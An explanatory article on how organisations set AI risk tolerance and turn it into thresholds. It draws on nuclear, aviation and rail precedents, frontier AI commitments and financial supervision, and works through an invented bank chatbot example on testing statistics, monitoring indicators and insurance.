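# How organisations set AI risk tolerance and turn it into thresholds

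## What AI risk tolerance means and how older industries set it

AI risk tolerance is the level of risk from an AI system that an organisation or a society is ready to bear to achieve its aims. A bank that lets software decide loan applications has a tolerance, whether or not anyone has written it down. So does a company that trains a large language model and releases it to the public, because releasing it means accepting some chance of harm. It is difficult to state that chance in advance and precisely enough that someone can later check whether the system stays within it. Nuclear and aviation regulators have done this for decades. Efforts to do it for AI are only a few years old, and businesses, governments, academics and civil society groups are trying several methods.

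### What NIST asks for and leaves open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop or use AI. The chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", but prescribes no level. NIST says organisations should first follow any existing rules from their sector, profession or regulator. Where none exist, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST does not explain what would make a tolerance reasonable.

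NIST gives reasons for stopping there. Tolerance depends on the use and its setting and on an organisation's priorities and resources, and it will probably shift as systems, policies and norms change. NIST expects businesses, governments, academia and civil society to keep developing and debating ways to weigh harms against costs and benefits. It also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable in some contexts until they settle how to specify tolerances. That is a large concession, because the rest of the framework helps an organisation manage risk once it has a tolerance.

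NIST comes close to setting a fixed limit in one passage, which says that development and deployment should stop safely if significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the organisation can manage the risk. The rule contains no number, and two careful people could disagree about whether a catastrophic risk is "present" in a given model. Measurement would not easily settle the disagreement. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify metrics, that laboratory results may differ from results in real use, and that a system's developer and the company deploying it may measure risk differently. It adds that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is low or high.

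NIST is now revising the framework. According to a note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The passage on tolerance mentions none of these subjects. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework after an update on 30 September 2026, and no revised text has appeared. Operators of critical infrastructure may get more specific guidance sooner, because in April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a companion document aimed at them.

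### The terms, with one example

Suppose that a company has trained a model that is very good at writing software, and that criminals could use it to break into a hospital's computers and shut down its wards. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The company might estimate a 3% chance per year that criminals will use its model in an attack that does $100 million of damage. It then adds a monitoring system that blocks suspicious requests, and its estimate falls to 0.8%. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The company may release the model if the residual risk is within its tolerance. Its risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk it chooses to take on. If it could tolerate 1%, it might still sell only to customers whose identity it has checked, to stay well below that limit. Some sources,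 particularly on business risk, use appetite and tolerance as synonyms.

A risk acceptance criterion is any rule, numerical or not, about when someone may accept a risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples from other industries, such as accepting a risk because the operator uses the best available technology or because the people exposed to it have consented. The paper points out that each type of criterion reflects an ethical view that its users rarely state. A consent rule puts individual rights first, while a limit on expected deaths leans towards general welfare. Regulators can build other concerns into a limit on deaths. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

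Debate about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, involves four kinds of limit in particular.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of a harm | The yearly chance of a $100 million attack using the model must stay below 1% |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do before it needs specified safeguards | If the model can break into a simulated hospital network unaided, the company must install monitoring before release |
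| Compute threshold | The number of operations used to train a model | Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations gets a closer examination |
| Red line | A capability or use, whatever the safeguards | The company never lets the model attack a working hospital |

Koessler and colleagues compare compute, capability and risk by how easy they are to measure and how closely they track harm. A developer can count training operations, and even forecast them before training starts, but the count is a poor guide to whether criminals could use the model to attack hospitals. Tests of hacking skill are a better guide. Still, a skilled model does little damage if criminals can't get access to it, or if hospitals have repaired the weaknesses it would exploit. Only risk estimates account for those factors, and they are "still highly unreliable". The paper therefore recommends compute thresholds as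 a first filter (EU law uses 10²⁵ operations in roughly this way) and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. Risk thresholds would mainly help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

Unlike all of these, a red line still applies whatever safeguards the company adds and however low it estimates the risk to be. With a capability threshold, the company may go ahead once it has installed the required monitoring.

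Companies and officials do not always keep to these labels. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used the phrase "risk thresholds" for limits that, as Koessler and colleagues note, the company had stated as model capabilities. A limit such as "the model must not be able to do X unless we have safeguard Y" does not show how much harm the company has agreed to accept, because it does not specify how likely the harm is with Y in place.

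### Risk to the organisation and risk to everyone else

Two companies could each announce a low tolerance for the hospital attack, one because it is worried about lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, and the other because it is worried about harm to patients. Koessler and colleagues call these business risks and societal risks, and limit their proposals to societal risks.

Ordinary corporate risk management deals largely with risks to the business. In October 2026, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduced a draft guide to help organisations describe technology risks, including those from AI, "in financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with the enterprise's other risks. This is a sensible way to divide a budget, but it counts a patient's death only as far as it harms the company's finances, mission or reputation. In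 its broader AI framework, NIST counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment, and notes that residual risk directly affects users and the communities around them.

A company that sets its tolerance by its own losses can therefore stay well within its limit while other people carry most of the danger. Industrial plants raised the same problem long ago. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it and benefits people further away. HSE observed that people want "extra" risks that others impose on them to be very much lower than the risks they choose. It concluded that the people who have to bear a risk should make the final judgement about whether it is tolerable, rather than experts alone, and that they are entitled to the best technical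 advice.

### How Britain published its nuclear limits

HSE's document grew out of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. Until then, by HSE's account, people had tended to regard the extent of industrial risks as a matter for experts. Many experts thought the numbers too uncertain and too hard for the public to grasp. Others said openly that most people wanted to believe there was no risk, and that discussion would only provoke objections. HSE published the first version in February 1988 and invited comment. It published a revised edition in 1992, after a second inquiry, into a planned station at Hinkley Point, had examined the document closely.

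The document distinguishes acceptable risks from tolerable ones, which AI policy often conflates. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it is. They will live with a tolerable risk for some benefit, provided that somebody keeps it under control, reviews it and reduces it further where possible.

HSE compared industrial risks with familiar ones. High-risk groups in industries such as mining faced about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying from their work. Road accidents killed over 5,000 people a year in Britain, roughly 1 in 10,000 of the population. Gas fires and explosions at home killed about 1 in a million people a year, and lightning killed about 1 in 10 million.

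The limits in use today match points on that scale. In the UK nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The upper limit is about the risk people run from traffic. The consultancy Risktec says hazardous industries around the world generally apply the same two figures to the public. For workers the upper limit is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000. Risktec says HSE chose that figure because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced.

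Koessler and colleagues state the British figures per plant per year, while Risktec states them as the risk to an individual per year. The two are equivalent for a family living beside one plant, but a limit per plant would allow three times the risk for a family living near three. An AI developer that adopted the "1 in 10,000" figure would have to say whether it covered one model, one company or all models together. With many companies releasing models, that choice could change the permitted risk many times over.

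A limit on individual risk also doesn't distinguish between a thousand separate deaths and one accident that kills a thousand people. Regulators who care about the difference set a series of limits, with the permitted frequency of accidents falling as the number of deaths rises. Engineers draw these limits on an F/N diagram, which plots the number of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. A series of limits may suit AI better than a single figure, because much of the worry about AI concerns rare and very large harms.

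### Aviation's one in a billion

The most quoted risk threshold comes from US aviation. In 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration issued guidance on failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Koessler and colleagues report that the guidance allows at most a one in a billion chance of such a failure per flight-hour.

Aviation regulators calculated the one-in-a-billion figure largely from accident records. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in 10 million per flight-hour for all system failures together. They then assumed, as a round guess, that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided the limit equally among them, which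 gave one in a billion for each. This gave engineers a target for a single system, such as the rudder controls, that they could check by analysis and testing before the aircraft carried passengers.

US nuclear regulation also sets limits on events inside the reactor. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four older industries, reports that American operators must show a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France sets a stricter limit on reactor failure. Engineers can work with a limit on core damage much more directly than with a limit on deaths among neighbours, because the chain of causes is shorter. A capability threshold for an AI model has the same advantage, but while physics determines how core damage leads to a radiation dose, whether a capable model leads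 to a closed hospital depends on what criminals decide to do.

Behrens and Özcan studied nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and the company must then demonstrate that its product meets it. Inspectors check compliance at the start and continue to check it afterwards. In AI, they found that private companies mostly govern themselves and that government oversight rests on voluntary commitments.

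### ALARP and GAMAB

A threshold by itself gives a company no reason to improve once it has passed. If the limit in the hospital example is 1% and the estimate is 0.8%, the company may stop work on safeguards, even if another filter would cost very little. British safety law deals with this through ALARP, the requirement to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The framework in which it now operates has three bands, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes for sites that handle dangerous chemicals:

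- In the intolerable band, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.
- In the middle band, the risk is tolerable only if the operator shows, for that particular case, that it is ALARP. The greater the risk, the fuller the demonstration.
- In the broadly acceptable band, the operator can usually rely on current codes, standards and good practice.

The usual test in the middle band is whether the cost of a further measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. For example, a plant might expose each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death per year, and a filter might halve that risk. The filter would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.4 over forty years. If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject a filter costing £1 million, but ALARP would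 require it, because £1 million is not grossly more than £800,000. The operator could refuse a filter costing £50 million. These figures are also invented, but they show that the operator has to pay for the measure in a close case.

Britain's current nuclear regulator, ONR, makes the tolerability of risk central to its framework for decisions, and HSE's later *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry. Operators make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough for its stated use. Behrens and Özcan consider that numerical limits matter less in Britain than in the United States because the regulator has to judge each case individually. Koessler and colleagues cite complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and holds back innovation. Vagueness would be a bigger problem for AI than for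 reactors, because AI does not yet have the decades of accepted practice that nuclear inspectors use to judge what is "reasonably practicable" for a cooling pump.

French railways use another rule, GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new rail system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in service. Nobody has to agree on a tolerable number of deaths or put a price on preventing one. Because the comparison covers the whole system, a designer may accept somewhat more danger at the platform edge in return for less at the junctions. The rule assumes that the existing system's record is known and its level of safety was good enough to keep.

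GAMAB suits an AI system that takes over an established job, such as driving a car, but it fits the hospital example badly. A company's model could pass when compared with a rival's model that is just as useful to criminals, but might fail when compared with a world in which criminals have no such help. The result therefore depends on the baseline used to measure marginal risk, the risk that a system adds, and GAMAB doesn't specify how to choose that baseline.

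### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 developers of frontier AI, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and what they would do to stay below that point. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

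"Intolerable" is HSE's word for the top band, but the companies committed to much less than a nuclear operator does. Under the text, they can define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting of use, so a company can keep the promise without naming a probability. The companies also set their own limits, whereas a regulator sets a nuclear operator's. They agreed to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate".

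A limit that a company sets for itself can still help if it is set early enough. Once a company has a finished model and a risk estimate, it has strong incentives to decide that the estimate is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold fixed beforehand makes this harder. They wrote a month after the Seoul summit, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds but no developer appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. In setting their thresholds, the three companies seemed to have considered mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how probable that harm was.

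### Can AI borrow the older methods?

The next summit was in France in early 2025. There, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) held a workshop on thresholds. People from nuclear power and aviation met staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and several other organisations. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the workshop and includes a section headed "Beware the analogy".

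Some workshop participants raised two objections to adopting a number like aviation's. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. People may also use them for almost anything, which makes their risk hard to estimate. Other participants replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

The reply is a fair answer to the point about data. An industry that waits for a long record of accidents must have the accidents first, as several did. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976. Nuclear engineers had few reactor accidents to count, so they estimated how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and combined those rates for each sequence of failures that could damage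 the core.

It does less to meet the objection about general use. A power reactor does one job on one site, and its component failures are not deliberate. Much of the danger in the hospital example comes from people who deliberately look for ways past safeguards and will try something else when one stops them. Tables of failure rates don't cover such people, so someone has to estimate what they would attempt and how often they would succeed. Several participants at the OECD workshop saw difficulty in this translation between a level of risk and a level of capability. They also cautioned that a probability can hide a value judgement, since "how safe is safe enough" remains a question about values however precise the estimate is.

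The objections are stronger for some kinds of harm than for others, and participants warned against applying one standard across areas where the evidence differs. Cybercrime is an established problem, with past attacks and losses to study. The risk that AI systems act autonomously in harmful ways is newer, so a number for it would depend much more on judgement.

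## A company that uses AI: from a tolerance statement to a release limit

A bank that uses AI to answer questions about its fees can set risk thresholds more easily than the developer of a general-purpose model can. The system has one task, its mistakes affect known customers, and the bank can count those mistakes. Banks also have experience setting limits for other risks. Their boards approve risk appetite statements, which set out how much of each kind of risk the bank will take on, and managers turn the statements into limits, such as a maximum loan to one borrower or a maximum number of hours a year that payment systems may be down.

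A board could extend its statement to AI with a line such as "we have a low appetite for AI that costs our customers money". Nobody can test a chatbot against "low" until someone decides which harm counts, how much of it the bank will accept, and what test result would show that the chatbot stays within that amount. Financial supervisors and industry bodies issued a lot of guidance on AI in 2025 and 2026, but most of it is clearer about who should make these decisions than about how.

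### What supervisors ask for

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS expects boards and senior managers to set a clear risk appetite for AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and the parts on controls for individual AI systems and on staff skills and technology take effect in October 2028.

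MAS had published draft guidelines in November 2025, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* describes. A bank would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one for impact, complexity and reliance, meaning how much the bank depends on the system without human oversight. It would rate both the risk before controls and the residual risk. Independent reviewers would examine the system before release. Afterwards the bank would monitor it, control changes, and have a procedure for retiring it if it exceeded the bank's risk tolerance.

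A bank can retire a system for exceeding its tolerance only if it has stated the tolerance in a way that lets someone tell when the system exceeds it. MAS lets each institution decide how to do this, so two Singapore banks with the same chatbot could choose very different limits. The industry wanted this latitude. ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, argued in its reply to the draft that oversight should be "anchored in context, use, and impact", and asked MAS to rely on existing technology rules where possible. According to Tan, MAS reported "strong support" among respondents for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk.

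In March 2026, MAS published a handbook with more practical detail, written with a consortium of financial firms. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* counts 17 recommendations in it, each with suggested actions, and notes that firms should adjust the measures to their business, their use of AI and their risk appetite. A bank that has described its risk appetite only as "low" will therefore find it hard to tell which measures it needs.

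The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. The department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* explains that the framework adapts NIST's, which asks organisations to document their risk tolerances and show that residual risk stays within them. More than 100 financial institutions took part in the work, and the framework has 230 control objectives, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. Many of these specify who owns a control and what evidence an auditor should find. This helps auditors, but a bank could have an owner and evidence for every control and still not know how many customers its chatbot misleads.

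A firm starts by answering a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, and the answers determine which controls apply. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* notes that this is "a subjective assessment" on which people in the same firm may disagree, and that a firm that underestimates its stage of adoption may leave out essential controls. The framework is voluntary, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) expects it to become a reference for examiners, internal auditors and contract negotiators.

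US banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty or misused model. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the version they had used since 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications but not a chatbot built on a large language model. One of the regulators stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", even for the models the guidance covers, according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management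 guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The regulators plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, proposed 12 sound practices for AI in June 2026. The first four cover governance across the whole organisation. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) says they emphasise the "pivotal role" of the board and senior management. Outside finance, the British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* also gives senior leaders the job of setting appetite and tolerance levels. AI Forum New Zealand's *Align with Organisational Risk Appetite* asks organisations to agree which AI risks are acceptable and when a use needs extra checks, approval or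 escalation, though a simple guide may be enough for low-risk uses.

### From "low appetite" to 1 in 2,000

Suppose that a bank wants to release a chatbot that answers questions about overdraft charges, transfer fees and the cost of repaying a loan early. It expects 40,000 of these conversations a month. (The bank and all its figures are invented.)

The bank's staff first classify the chatbot using the scales in the MAS draft. Its impact is moderate, because a wrong answer can cost a customer money but will rarely ruin anyone. Its complexity is high, because it runs on a language model from an outside supplier. The bank's reliance on it is also high, because no employee takes part in most conversations. A tool that summarises internal meeting notes would rate lower on all three scales, and a short acceptable-use policy might be enough for it.

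Next, the bank defines the harm as "a customer receives a wrong statement about a fee that could cost them $20 or more". The words "could cost" make the definition stricter than the board's statement about money actually lost, but they let testers judge an answer without knowing what the customer did next. The $20 floor keeps trivial mistakes out of the count. Because the definition counts a $20 error and a $15,000 error on a mortgage equally, the bank adds a separate rule that the chatbot must refer every question about repaying a mortgage to an employee.

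The board then uses its judgement to set the limit at 10 harmed customers a month, since no formula produces this number. The directors might look at complaints about their human advisers, the likely size of the losses, and what they would be willing to defend to customers in public. The limit depends heavily on whose losses they count. If the average error costs a customer $60 and the bank refunds it, 10 errors a month cost the bank $600. A thousand errors would cost it $60,000, which a large bank might hardly notice, so a tolerance based on the bank's own finances could be a hundred times looser.

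To turn the limit into something testers can use, the bank needs a metric, and it chooses the share of fee conversations that contain a harmful error. Ten in 40,000 is 1 in 4,000. That is the permitted rate among answers that reach customers, but the bank also reviews answers before it sends them, using software that compares each one with the fee table and staff who look at doubtful cases. This review catches half of the harmful errors. The model may therefore make 20 errors a month, of which 10 get through:

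permitted error rate = 10 ÷ (40,000 × 0.5) = 1 in 2,000

The board sets its tolerance as a number of people, but the test uses a rate, so the permitted rate falls as the number of conversations rises. If the chatbot grows to 80,000 conversations a month, the model may err in only 1 in 4,000 of them. If the bank has written "1 in 2,000" into its procedures and staff forget the calculation behind it, the bank will then allow twice as much harm without anyone having decided to.

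### How many test conversations are enough

The bank runs the chatbot through 500 test conversations and specialists find no harmful errors. However, a chatbot that makes a harmful error in 1 of every 2,000 conversations would get the same result 78% of the time.

To find out how long an error-free run has to be, let p be the true error rate and n the number of test conversations. If the conversations are independent, so that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on the error rate at the value of p where this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Zero errors in n independent conversations therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate, a result statisticians call the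 rule of three.

The clean run of 500 therefore only rules out rates above about 1 in 167. To bring the bound down to 1 in 2,000, the bank needs 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 clean conversations. If a specialist takes three minutes to check each one, that is 300 hours of work, which a bank can afford. The cost rises in proportion as the permitted rate falls, and a limit of 1 in a million would take three million clean conversations. (The same arithmetic leads to the enormous road-testing distances for driverless cars.)

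The 95% means that a chatbot exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time, and a worse one less often. It is not the probability that a chatbot with a clean run meets the limit, which would also depend on how good the chatbot was likely to be before the test. The 5% is also a choice about risk, and a bank that preferred 1% would need about 9,200 clean conversations.

A good model can also fail this test. One that errs in only 1 of 20,000 conversations, a tenth of the rate the limit allows, still has about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 6,000. The bank can reject fewer good models by running a longer test and allowing a few errors in it.

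| Harmful errors allowed in the test | Conversations needed | Chance that a model ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 92% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 97% |
| 3 | 15,500 | 99% |

All four tests give the same 95% assurance, provided the bank chooses one before it starts. If testers find an error at conversation 5,000 and only then decide to use the 9,500-conversation test, the model gets a second chance to pass, which the calculation does not include. Testing several versions has a similar effect. Suppose the bank tries five versions of the chatbot, each with an error rate exactly at the limit, and releases whichever completes 6,000 conversations without an error. There is a 23% chance that at least one passes.

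### When a clean test misleads

The formula assumes that test conversations resemble real ones and are independent of each other, that the model stays the same after the test, and that whoever marks the answers recognises every harmful error. Any of these assumptions can be badly wrong in a bank.

Whether the chatbot passes can depend on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose that 5% of real fee conversations concern early repayment of a personal loan, and that the chatbot gets 1 in 50 of those wrong but makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000, twice the limit. A test with the same mix as real life would contain 300 conversations about early repayment, and the chatbot would almost certainly fail. If the people who wrote the test included only 30, the chatbot would pass more than half the time. Drawing the test from real customers' questions would help the bank get the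 mix right. Before release, it has only questions that customers put to its staff, and people may write differently to a machine. A pilot, in which employees check every answer before it goes out, gives the bank a better sample.

Test conversations are not independent if many of them are rewordings of the same question. Writing 6,000 conversations from scratch is tedious, so testers might write 600 and have software rephrase each one ten ways. The chatbot will probably get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, because they test the same knowledge, such as how a particular fee works. In the extreme case, the ten versions provide no more information than one, so the bank has only 600 independent trials and its upper bound is 1 in 200, ten times higher than it believes.

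When errors are correlated, a single fault can also affect many customers after release. If the bank raises a transfer fee and nobody updates the document that the chatbot consults, every customer who asks about that fee gets the wrong answer. That is perhaps 800 people in a week, when the bank may have expected ten unrelated mistakes over a month. This could happen even if the chatbot did very well on its test the month before.

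The model does not change in that example, but suppliers do change their models, and banks change the instructions and documents that go with them. A test result applies only to the combination that the bank tested, so the bank needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep the version fixed or give notice before changing it. The bank also remains responsible for a model it buys from someone else. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS holds institutions accountable for third-party AI in their services. After a small change, the bank can rerun its old conversations and look for answers that differ. This catches new faults with little work, but it is weak evidence about the overall error rate if developers have already used those conversations to correct the chatbot. After a major update, the bank needs to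 test the chatbot on another 6,000 new conversations.

Many companies use a second AI model to grade test answers, because it is much cheaper than 300 hours of specialists' time. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful errors, a clean result supports a bound of 3/(0.8n), and the bank needs 7,500 conversations instead of 6,000. If it misses half, the bank needs 12,000. This correction works only when the misses are random. If the grader makes the same mistake about a fee as the chatbot, it will miss every such error, however many conversations the bank tests. The bank can estimate the grader's miss rate by having specialists mark a sample of the same answers, including some they know to be wrong.

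The claim that review catches half of the errors needs the same scrutiny, because the limit depends on it. The bank could add 100 wrong answers to the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 60%. If reviewers catch only 40%, a model at the limit would harm 12 customers a month. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, which tend to be plausible. A cautious bank would assume that review catches 40% and require the model to err in no more than 1 of 2,400 conversations. This stricter limit includes a safety margin, a gap between the limit and the estimated risk that allows for error, and it requires another 1,200 test conversations.

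### Warning levels, stop levels and exceptions

Once the chatbot is in use, the bank can count the errors its reviewers catch but can't directly count the ones they miss. If review does stop half the errors, reviewers of a model at the limit will catch about ten a month, and another ten will reach customers. The bank can therefore use caught errors as a key risk indicator, a measurable signal that stands in for the level of risk.

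Suppose the bank sets a warning level at 5 caught errors in a month and a stop level at 10. A model that averages one caught error a month, a tenth of the limit, would almost never trigger even the warning. A model twice as bad as the limit would average 20 and reach the stop level in more than 99% of months. A model exactly at the limit would reach the stop level in about 54% of months. The warning level matters because it prompts staff to look for a cause at 5 caught errors, while the chatbot is probably still within the board's tolerance.

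The phrase "10 customers a month" is also ambiguous, because the number harmed varies by chance. If the board means an average, a chatbot that meets it exactly will harm more than ten customers in about four months out of ten. If the board means a maximum that the bank should stay within in 95% of months, the average has to be about six, and the limit on the model tightens to roughly 1 in 3,200. The board should specify which it means in the statement, because otherwise managers will decide after a bad month, when they have a reason to prefer the average.

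A more dangerous flaw is that the indicator can improve because the reviewers get worse. If they grow careless and catch 30% of errors instead of 50%, while the model still makes 20 errors a month, the number caught falls from 10 to 6. The chatbot then appears to have improved on the bank's chart, even though the number of harmed customers has risen from 10 to 14. The bank therefore also needs a key control indicator, a measurable signal of how well a safeguard works. It can get one by repeating the exercise with planted wrong answers every month.

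The bank can also have specialists reread a random sample of answers that customers received. Even if harmful answers were at the board's limit of 1 in 4,000, a monthly sample of 1,000 would usually contain none, so one month without a harmful answer is only weak evidence that the bank is within the limit. If all 12,000 answers reread over a year are harmless, then by the rule of three the rate among delivered answers is probably below the limit. Complaints arrive sooner, but they undercount the harm because many customers never discover that the advice was wrong.

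A stop level is useful only if the bank can stop using the AI. Customers in the 40,000 conversations would still need answers, so the bank needs either trained staff in reserve or a plain page of fees to send them to. Without either, managers who reach the stop level will find reasons to keep the AI running.

For the same reason, the bank should name in advance who may grant an exception. It shouldn't be the manager who runs the chatbot, because that manager's budget benefits from it. The bank might let its chief risk officer extend operation for 14 days after a warning, but require the board's risk committee to approve any use beyond the stop level. The committee would record its reasons, arrange refunds for the customers affected and set an expiry date, because an open-ended exception would raise the bank's tolerance without the board having debated it.

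### What insurance adds

The bank might also buy insurance against claims over its chatbot's advice. This would not change the number of wrong answers, but it would limit the bank's losses in a very bad month. Because the insurer would have to pay for errors, it would have a reason to ask how the bank tests for them, and its premium would give the bank a second estimate of the risk.

Insurance cover for AI became harder to find in some ways and easier in others in 2025 and 2026. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and some other wrongs, such as defamation, so the exclusions matter little for advice about fees. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional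 liability policies, which would normally cover a claim over bad financial advice. A bank's professional liability policy may therefore stop covering the chatbot when it is renewed.

Insurers have a particular reason to be wary. They can absorb many unrelated losses, because good luck at one client offsets bad luck at another. But thousands of companies now run services on a handful of language models, so a single faulty update could produce claims from many of those companies in the same week.

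Other firms sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. It pays for certain losses when an AI system's performance falls far below the level Armilla first measured. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Such policies need an initial measurement of performance, so a bank that has done its 6,000-conversation test has much of the evidence an insurer would want.

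Neither kind of policy would cover much of the harm the board decided to tolerate. Ten customers a month at $60 each comes to $7,200 a year, which is likely to be less than the bank's deductible. A policy that pays only after a fall in performance may also pay out too late. If the model's error rate rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, about 100 customers a month receive harmful advice, ten times the board's limit. But the chatbot's accuracy falls only from 99.95% to 99.5%, so a policy that requires a fall of several percentage points would pay nothing.

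## Driverless cars: comparison with human drivers

A driverless taxi has one main task, like the bank's chatbot, but its mistakes can kill people. Driverless cars also have the best evidence about risk of any use of AI. Police forces have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and companies in the United States must report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, also publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

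### Four meanings of "safe enough"

The simplest criterion is that a driverless car should crash no more often than the average human driver in the same place. This follows the reasoning of GAMAB, the French railway rule, with human drivers as the existing system. However, the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA objects that this bar is too low in the title of *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026).

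Britain chose a stricter standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law already applies this benchmark to people. In June 2026 the government published draft principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* counts ten of them. They are based on behaviour in five areas, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*: controlling the vehicle, responding to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions.

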